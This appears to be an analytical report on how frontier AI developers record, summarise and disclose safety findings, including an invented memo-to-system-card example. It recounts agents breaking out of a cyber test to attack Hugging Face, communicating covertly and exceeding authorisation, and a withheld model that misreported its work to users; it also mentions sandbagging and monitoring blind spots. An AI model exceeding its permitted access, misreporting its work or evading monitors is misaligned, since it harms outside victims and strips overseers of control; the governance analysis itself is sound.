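# Internal safety records at frontier AI developers: what they show about governance and how they are disclosed or withheld

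## Internal safety records and the decisions they record

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each of these five has published a safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. Developers usually also publish a system card with each new model, which summarises the model's tests and safeguards. Internal safety records far outnumber these public documents. They are the test results, memos, incident logs, contracts, minutes and board papers that staff produce while they build and release models.

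An outside assessor is anyone who judges a developer's safety claims without being employed by it, such as an auditor, regulator, researcher or journalist. Assessors want internal records because a framework sets out what a developer intends to do, and only a record from the time can show what it did. Later accounts come from people who know how things turned out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They accept that many details should stay confidential, so they propose that independent experts inspect them under secure conditions. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have experience of the problem and a stake in the proposed remedy.

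### Who takes part in a safety decision

A test team measures what a model can do and tries to get past its safeguards. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a developer even has such a team. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

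Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), test results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, but the framework does not identify them, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* points out. The group makes recommendations to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the decision and may do so without the group. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft risk reports, periodic documents in which the company argues how large the risks from its models are. Colleagues look for weaknesses in each report, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve it.

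The executives answer to a board. Anthropic and the company through which OpenAI does business are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside stockholders' interests. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees safety decisions. Anthropic's risk reports go to both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company.

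Outside evaluators take part at the developer's invitation. OpenAI's framework provides for independent tests when the company judges that a release warrants them and a suitable tester is available. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar". Anthropic must also arrange a review, public or private, of all or part of a risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. OpenAI has since widened its offer and will let outsiders assess its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use), safeguards, capability tests and critical misalignment incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

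### An invented finding, from memo to system card

The company, the people and the figures in this example are invented. The rules of OpenAI and Anthropic that appear beside them are real.

On 3 March two testers write a memo about the filter meant to stop a new model from helping anyone grow a dangerous pathogen. They had written 60 conversations to try to get past the filter, and 9 succeeded. After engineers retrained the filter, the testers ran the same 60 conversations again, and 2 succeeded. The testers warn that the second result is weak evidence about new attacks, because the engineers had used the same conversations to retrain the filter. They ask for two more weeks to write new ones. Even this memo, the fullest record in the chain, omits a manager's remark in the corridor that a delay was out of the question.

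On 6 March the advisory group recommends in a one-page document that the company release the model, provided that it monitors accounts for misuse from the first day. The group reports that the success rate of attacks has fallen from 15 per cent to about 3 per cent. It leaves out the reuse of the conversations, the request for two weeks and the objection of a member who wanted to wait.

A company that followed OpenAI's framework would preserve more of this information. Its staff would compile a Safeguards Report, which should include "any notable limitations" of the evidence, and OpenAI promises to document both the reports that reach the SAG and the group's decision and reasoning. The record would then contain both the testers' caution and the recommendation that disregarded it. The dissent might still go unrecorded, because the group's chair makes any final decision on its behalf and the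 framework does not require anyone to record a minority view.

On 9 March an executive sends an email approving the release for 12 March and allowing monitoring to start three weeks late. The email records the decision and the date but not the reason, which is that the company had promised a large customer access by 15 March. It made that promise in a side letter, a separate and usually unpublished agreement that adds to or changes the main contract for one party, and nobody attaches the letter to the safety file.

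Actual company rules require less at this step. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's reasoning internally, but its framework's list of leadership's duties includes no matching promise for the executive who accepts the remaining risk. The company also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though that public statement may differ from a note made at the time of the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts for consistency with the safety policy, and that review might have caught the side letter if the officer had counted it as major.

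On 11 March the executives brief a board committee. One slide describes the safeguards as adequate and the monitoring as "in progress", and the minutes record that the committee received an update. The committee never learns that the monitoring was a condition of release. How much a real committee learns depends on what it is sent without having to ask. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* provides for company leadership to brief the Safety and Security Committee on evaluations for major releases, and the committee can also demand reports under the framework. Anthropic has committed to sending its board and trust the risk report, the decision and the internal feedback, so they receive staff criticism of the report along with the report itself. It normally sends these after the executives have approved the report.

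The system card is published with the model on 12 March. Its paragraph on the filter reads: "Our testers found a small number of ways around this safeguard. We strengthened it before release. Account monitoring provides a further layer of protection." The first two sentences are true, but the third will not be true until account monitoring starts on 2 April. The paragraph omits this start date, the 60 conversations and the 2 that still worked.

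Most of the information lost in the example is lost through ordinary summarising, as each person had to write a shorter document than the one they had read. A real chain may lose less at some steps and more at others. But the example shows why an assessor who has only the last document cannot reconstruct the first.

### Four questions to put to a record

Internal records can show what a company knew and when. In the example, the evidence is the memo's date, nine days before release. Public documents give the date of an announcement, but not how much earlier the company knew what it announced. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI found that its model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. Its earlier assessment was that Astra might have reached that level. The internal test reports would show how the evidence built up between the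 two statements.

In a harder case, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company was not running monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. That may well be right. Records from before the test could confirm it if they contain a low estimate of the model's capabilities, or contradict it if they contain a warning.

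An organisation chart shows only who is supposed to make a decision. OpenAI's leadership may act with the SAG's advice, against it or without it, and these are different decisions even when the outcome is the same. An assessor therefore needs to know who decided, when, and which papers that person had in front of them.

*What was traded against safety?* It may have been a launch date, a customer, computing power or a competitor's release. Developers seldom quantify the trade-off, but Constantin says OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Pachocki attributed the earlier absence of monitoring to misjudgement and did not mention expense. Budget requests and planning notes from the time could show whether expense also played a part.

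To judge whether a company's practice matched its promise, an assessor needs the wording in force on the day. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework. Small changes in wording can matter. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the SAG reviews the relevant reports for every deployment in scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, and adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. The later text is a blog post and may be a loose description of the same practice; minutes of the SAG's meetings would settle the point. Some promises also allow exceptions. Anthropic undertakes either to keep its practice in line with what a risk report describes or to track and report noteworthy departures, so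 a noteworthy departure breaks the promise only if the company fails to track and report it.

### The kinds of record

The table lists the main kinds of record and how public each usually is. Practices differ between companies, and a lawsuit or a leak can quickly change how public a record is.

| Record | Maker | Content | Usual audience | Usual publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test memo or capability report | Test team | Method, results, doubts about the method | Advisory group, executives | Internal; a summary may reach the system card |
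| Recommendation or decision note | Advisory group, executives | Judgement of the risk, conditions, approval | Executives, board committee | Internal |
| System card | Developer's staff | Summary of tests and safeguards for a model | Customers, researchers, press | Public, but selective |
| Risk report | In-house experts, with executive approval | Argument about the size of the risks | Board, staff, public | Public, often with redactions |
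| Incident log or investigation report | Security and engineering staff, sometimes outsiders | Events, causes, response | Managers, sometimes regulators | Internal; public after some serious cases |
| Retention rule or exception | Legal, privacy and engineering staff | How long the company keeps data, and for whom it departs from the rule | Staff, the customer concerned | General rule public, exceptions mostly private |
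| Side letter or other private contract | Lawyers for both parties | Special terms on access, price, data or testing | The parties | Secret |
| Board and committee papers | Executives, board secretary | Briefings, minutes, resolutions | Directors | Secret |
| Public-benefit disclosure | A PBC, or a nonprofit that controls one | Account of how it pursues its mission | Stockholders, officials | Varies |
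| Staff report of a breach | An employee, then an investigator | The suspected breach and the findings | Executives, board | Internal |
| Outside evaluator's report | Evaluator | Tests, conclusions, disagreements | The developer | Public in part, on terms in the contract |

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort the same material by what an auditor can learn from it. In their scheme, structural information (policies, organisation charts) and much procedural information (internal reports, control designs) describe how a company should work. Operational information (staff interviews, incident records, internal test outputs) and technical information (logs, code, model evaluations) come closer to showing how it actually works. An assessor who receives many policies may therefore still have no evidence on the fourth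 question. Gomez and colleagues also find little evidence that current checks on developers extend beyond models and security to governance, or to whether a company follows its own framework.

### Secret, redacted, for the regulator only, or never written

A record is secret when the company keeps all of it internal, though outsiders may still know that it exists. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. An assessor can ask for such a document by name instead of having to guess which records exist.

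Anthropic's policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy among the reasons for redacting a risk report. The company promises to disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full final text, so many people can tell whether the redactions mislead. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes. A summary such as the invented system card reads as if it were complete, without the marks that show where a redaction removed something.

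Other records go only to a public authority, which can compare them with the company's public claims. Everyone else has to rely on the authority's diligence. The law also limits what the authority can ask for. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union, and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond those requirements. A regulator may have no right to the records of these additional practices.

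Finally, there may be no record at all, because people decided in conversation, nobody ran the test, or logging was off. The monitoring that was missing for the model that broke into Hugging Face could not have produced any alerts, whatever other logs OpenAI kept. A demand for documents can't fill this kind of gap, so an assessor has to interview the people who were there. Outsiders also can't tell a record that never existed from one that staff deleted on schedule, unless the company has kept a list of what it deletes.

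## Safety findings and the decision to release a model

A safety finding is a recorded result or judgement about a model's dangers or the strength of its safeguards, such as the testers' memo in the invented example. Executives who decide whether to release a model read these findings or summaries of them, and anything the testers left out of the full version is hard to recover later.

### What a full finding contains

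To interpret a safety finding, a reader first needs to know which version of the model the testers used, what tools it had, which safeguards were on and what counted as a success. Developers keep training a model while they test it, so a result from an early version may not hold for the one they release.

A reader then needs to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the most that a model can do, which is called elicitation, because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look safe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the features that developers' frameworks share. In October 2024, however, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model attempt a task several times and keeping the best answer, or asking it to reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated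 its models. Its internal Capability Report described the gaps, so staff who read it could allow for them. Outsiders learned of them from a review that Anthropic published with a new version of its policy.

Raw results consist of counts and transcripts, which allow calculations that a summary does not. In the invented memo, 2 of 60 conversations got past the retrained filter. Even if all 60 conversations had been new, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 0.4 to 11.5 per cent. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 30 chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have an 82 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Readers cannot calculate these figures from a system card that mentions "a small number of ways around this safeguard".

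Developers should also state what kind of evidence supports their findings about alignment, meaning how far a model does what people intend. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* ("OpenAI found a blind spot in AI safety") reports on an OpenAI article that distinguishes fixed tests, observation of models in real use, and hostile audits in which AI agents look for bad behaviour. Fixed tests let a developer compare successive models, but they cover only known problems, and a model may recognise a test and adjust its answers. Hostile audits find failures that fixed tests miss, but they don't show how often those failures happen in ordinary use.

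Some of the uncertainty in a safety finding cannot be expressed as a confidence interval. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. A full finding of this kind would name the people who made the assessments and show how far they disagreed.

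The dissents and the recommendation come last in the file. OpenAI may soon give dissent a fixed place there. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's guidelines include approvals by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, as well as dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a plan has failed and write down why. OpenAI describes full safety cases as something it is building towards, and it was still writing the framework that would turn these practices into rules.

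### What system cards and risk reports publish

A system card is published with a model and concentrates on that model's tests. Anthropic's risk reports share much of this content, but Anthropic publishes them every three to six months, independently of releases. Each report covers all the models publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. An outsider may therefore have only the system card on launch day. However, if Anthropic judges a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks at release.

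In each risk report, Anthropic must give test results for each model covered, discuss how well its safeguards work, estimate the risk that remains for each threat, and explain whether the benefits justify the total risk. It must also review its earlier decisions, including noteworthy cases where its practice departed from the previous report.

Most of what the report leaves out, compared with a full finding, concerns how Anthropic reached its judgement. Staff criticism of the draft goes to the executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy does not list it among the report's contents. The list also omits earlier drafts and tests that staff planned but did not run. A reader of the public version can therefore follow Anthropic's argument without learning what colleagues said against it. GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but says they still depend largely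 on what the company reports about itself.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI first decides which dangers to measure. Its 2025 framework has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must offer a plausible and measurable route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be something people could not have caused with the tools available around 2021. For each category, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews and approves a threat model, which describes how the harm could occur.

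Testers then compare the model with two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help making a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI also watches for sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real conditions. If testers can't overcome sandbagging, they are supposed to assume a cautious upper bound for what the model can do.

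A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Leadership decides after the SAG gives its advice on the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, that advice can range from approving the release to asking for more tests or stronger protections.

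Much depends on how the SAG interprets words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently", which careful people can apply differently to the same results. The SAG's notes on how it interpreted these words would give an assessor information that the framework does not.

Astra is the hardest test of the framework's text so far. For each category, OpenAI commits to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and was preparing another version of the framework.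 By 3 September OpenAI had announced that Astra was at the Critical level, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which calls the model "previously released".

None of this shows that OpenAI broke its rule, because the company may have settled on a Critical standard during those weeks or before them. Comparing the dated document that set the standard with the SAG's advice on Astra would show whether OpenAI set the standard before testing the safeguards against it or wrote the standard to fit safeguards it already had.

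OpenAI has since described a procedure in which a model moves from research to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and then to external deployment. The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at every stage. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about the model's alignment, and gives alignment more weight as the model gains wider access.

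### Anthropic's procedure

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that nobody will keep.

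The procedure centres on two public documents. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments, but it publicly grades its progress and keeps old roadmaps online for comparison. It also promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and after launching them it replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

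Anthropic justifies its decisions in the risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what should follow for release or further development. When a decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. Whether a decision relies that heavily on the argument is a question of interpretation, and the policy assigns such questions to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who would otherwise approve the report. Anthropic should keep a record of that decision.

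Anthropic must commission a full external review when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, in addition to any review the trust requests. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research appears to be doubling the pace of AI progress. Redactions are significant if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each make that judgement.

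The rules for the review are strict. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, with redactions only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require them, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They also assess whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They may publish anything except confidential details, such as a model's architecture or size, and may criticise how Anthropic treated them. The timing is a weakness, because executives have normally approved the report before the review starts. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review before the board and trust consider the report.

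About once a year the company also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. The check does not assess substance, so it could confirm that executives received the staff's criticism but not that they had a good answer to it.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the main point in a November 2026 post, which names GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

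Most of the detail comes from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal. Jain's quoted words are also a company statement, though the newspaper chose which to print. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said the same of how the model reported its work to users.

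The rest is the newspaper's paraphrase, which thezvi quotes at length. According to the newspaper, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Mint adds that the model had improved in being less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that kept within its limits. The October launch date also comes from press reports.

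Public evidence suggests that safety findings changed OpenAI's decision, since it had planned a launch and dropped it after the tests went badly. It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. According to thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman told CNBC that dropping the launch was the normal course of business and that the model would not have been good for users. Safety and product quality could both have been reasons for the decision, and minutes of the discussion could show which was decisive.

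OpenAI has not disclosed the bar itself either. Jain and the press accounts give no scores, no pass mark and no date on which anyone set one. The framework's published levels don't supply a pass mark because alignment is not among its three tracked categories. But the framework calls for a safeguards report on misalignment when a model has High or Critical capabilities in any tracked category. GPT-6.1 Astra very probably had such capabilities, given its predecessor's Critical level, so an assessor could ask for that report by name.

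The same assessor should ask for GPT-6 Astra's results on the same tests. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, which involved no real systems. The institute's tests are not OpenAI's own, but the finding is still a reason to ask whether OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra to the standard that its successor failed, or set that standard afterwards.

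### Models in use inside the company

A developer may already be using a model internally when it decides whether to release it. Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has advanced cyberattack capabilities, was available internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it. During such a period, employees may rely on a model that has no public system card.

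Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue in the report that this use is safe. The report could focus on the developer's most capable or riskiest internal model, and the evidence on insider threats would go mainly to regulators, in confidence. Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice also address internal use, and their guide is meant to provide a single format that would satisfy all three.

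Charnock and Malik (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, sort information about these deployments into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each. The balance is likely to differ by category. Information about capabilities would show outsiders, including competitors, how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Usage figures could reveal how much of the next model's code the current one writes, but also how the company organises its research. A full account of monitoring helps readers judge whether it works, but also makes it easier for an attacker or a badly behaved model to avoid. Governance information seems the easiest to publish, since knowing who approved internal use, and when, would be of very little use to an attacker.

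OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules for using models internally. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model at the High level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days run from the determination, not from first use, so a model could be in use for six weeks with no public analysis and no breach of the rule if staff took a few weeks to reach their view. To check whether the delay was reasonable, an assessor needs the dates of first employee access and of the determination, and the test results from the period between them.

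### Signs that a judgement was fitted to a launch date

A safety judgement made just before a launch isn't suspect for that reason alone, since some judgements have to be made late. It helps to compare changes in the conclusion with changes in the evidence. Suppose a draft on Monday calls for more tests and a draft on Thursday calls the safeguards adequate. If a new test result arrived on Wednesday, the drafts show that staff learned something. If only a reminder of the launch date arrived, the drafts suggest that staff changed their conclusion to meet the schedule. Final reports rarely preserve this sequence, so dated drafts are valuable evidence even when they are rough.

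Changes to thresholds are partly public. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording better tracked the threat it was concerned about. It published a marked-up copy showing which words changed. The copy doesn't show whether the people who proposed the change already had results from a model close to the old threshold.

An earlier change is harder to classify. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and in the next version of the policy it extended the interval to six months. It said the extra days had allowed better elicitation and the longer interval would prevent rushed work. That explanation is credible, but the change also made the rule easier to meet. Memos from before the missed deadline would support the explanation if they showed staff already complaining that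 three months was too short. The 2026 rewrite may have such a history. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite describes pushing for it for about a year and wanting to remove requirements that were distorting the company's safety work. If documents from that year confirm this account, it is less likely that Anthropic rewrote the policy to allow the release of one particular model.

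Overruled recommendations should be interpreted more carefully than they usually are. OpenAI's leadership can reject the SAG's advice, and one rejection with written reasons may be good management, but a run of rejections that all bring a launch forward would be much more worrying. A record with no rejections is ambiguous, because an advisory group may learn which recommendations its leaders will accept and stop making the others.

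Tests that staff dropped for lack of time leave a trace only if someone wrote a plan at the start. An assessor can compare that plan with the results and ask about each missing test. In the invented example, the testers' request for two more weeks serves the same purpose. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had begun to track gaps in its elicitation systematically, so there should be a log of them, and an assessor would have reason to ask about entries that cluster shortly before launches.

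### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a finding private, but none of these reasons justifies withholding a whole document. The strongest is the risk of misuse. If a tester finds wording that makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen, the developer should not publish the wording or the answer. It can still publish the number of attempts, the number that succeeded and the date of the test. Sometimes even the success rate could encourage attackers, which justifies delaying publication until engineers have repaired the safeguard.

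A company can justify withholding details of how it protects its models, such as where its monitoring has blind spots, on security grounds. Those grounds don't justify withholding whether the monitoring was running on the day of release, once that day has passed and the company has closed any gap in the monitoring.

Test contamination occurs when published test questions enter training data and later models score well because they were trained on the answers. Publication may also make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested. These risks are a good reason to withhold a test's questions and detailed scenarios until the developer retires it, but a weak reason to withhold scores or a general description of the method.

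None of these reasons justifies withholding dissent, an overruled recommendation or a list of tests not run, except where the text repeats a dangerous detail. Companies have other grounds for keeping such material private. Staff may write less frankly if they expect their words to become public, and Anthropic also allows redactions for intellectual property and for contracts with third parties. Intellectual property is the broadest of these grounds because it includes "other confidential business information", a phrase that could describe almost any internal memo.

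Under its own rules for external review, Anthropic does not redact a report for expert reviewers bound to confidentiality merely because the material is sensitive or might leak. By that standard, misuse, security and commercial secrecy are reasons to keep details from the public, but they don't prevent a trusted outsider from reading the full report.

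## Incident logs and investigation reports

Unlike a safety finding, which comes from a planned test, an incident record starts with an unplanned event, such as an alert from monitoring software or a call from another company. A responder opens a ticket, a dated entry that staff update as they work on the problem. Staff also discuss the problem in messages, which may be the only record of their doubts. Later, someone compiles a timeline, names a cause and lists the repairs. Because these later parts are written with hindsight, an assessor should check them against the alerts, tickets and messages.

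An incident is a harder test of governance than a planned evaluation. In an evaluation, the developer chooses the question, the date and the conditions, and can leave an unwelcome result until the next meeting. During an incident, staff may have only hours to decide whether to stop work that colleagues need, often before they understand what is happening, and the person on call may not have the authority to stop it. An incident with a victim outside the company also produces records that the developer does not control.

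### The Hugging Face breach, entry by entry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. The company published an account of the incident, with dates, in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

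The chain began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a file it could not find. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the server became an improvised message board, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of the forbidden internet access. Some staff therefore knew more than six weeks before the attack that agents on separate tasks were communicating. In its account, OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom it told, or whether anyone had to decide what to do about it.

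On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". This is the most important entry in the chain because people had looked at the evidence and could have recommended a stop, but did not. The word "advised" suggests that someone else made the final decision, but OpenAI has not named that person.

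The judgement may have looked reasonable that day, because responders expect some alarming activity from agents in a cyberattack test. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had gained administrator control of the server on 26 June, a day before the alert. The responders' advice is much harder to defend if the original ticket includes this fact; otherwise, they were working from incomplete information.

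Late on 4 July the agents' traffic made the server unavailable. The next day responders found signs of the administrator-level compromise, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server, without the agents' old messages, came online on 6 July. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know at that point that the message board existed, or how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet the same report describes responders identifying a message board on 27 June. The June ticket would show whether the information failed to reach those leaders in nine days or the description of 27 June was partly based on hindsight.

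Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) adds that OpenAI "gave approval" for the restart and that its researchers then launched at least tens of thousands of agents. Neither account identifies who approved the restart. The repairs had closed the server flaws that responders knew about but had not changed the models, which had spent weeks looking for ways around their limits.

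The chief scientist explained the missing monitoring by saying that OpenAI had underestimated the model. This entry also makes that explanation less plausible for 7 July than for May, because by 7 July responders had known for two days that agents could take over an internal server. The person who approved the restart may not have known this. If anyone recorded the approval, the record should list what the approver had read.

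Agents regained internet access in the first hours of 8 July and had a new message board the same day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. If a member of staff ended the runs, there should be a record of who did it and why.

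Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. According to the blogger Dubach, it cut off access on 13 July. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe.

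On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents' activity on the company's own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. Responders following it up on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) stresses that OpenAI understood its role only after Hugging Face had gone public. That is true, although OpenAI found the credentials in its own inquiry and might have made the connection anyway.

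Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Missing a sign and failing to act on one call for different remedies. Better monitoring helps with the first, but on 27 June the monitoring worked and people still decided to continue.

OpenAI's report ends with a table of key events that gives the times of many of the agents' actions to the minute. The table omits the team's observation in May, the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, all of which appear only in the body of the report. A reader who relied on the table would see a technical failure with hardly any human decisions in it. A second timeline showing those decisions would therefore be useful. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend, so an assessor could also ask whether the people with authority to stop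 a test were on duty or within reach.

### What each investigation could see

OpenAI had its own logs, systems and staff. It also hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, which OpenAI says helped validate its understanding of the incident. These experts assisted the company's outside lawyers, an arrangement that can keep the experts' working papers confidential.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from the main message board. They also spoke in some depth to nine researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no access to the research model that drove the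 attack.

They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions beforehand. Six concerned the models, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended, and how well OpenAI had investigated and repaired it.

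OpenAI's report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The published findings therefore barely cover the two human decisions that matter most. The outside investigators had agreed not to assess the company's response, and OpenAI has so far published about a sentence on each decision.

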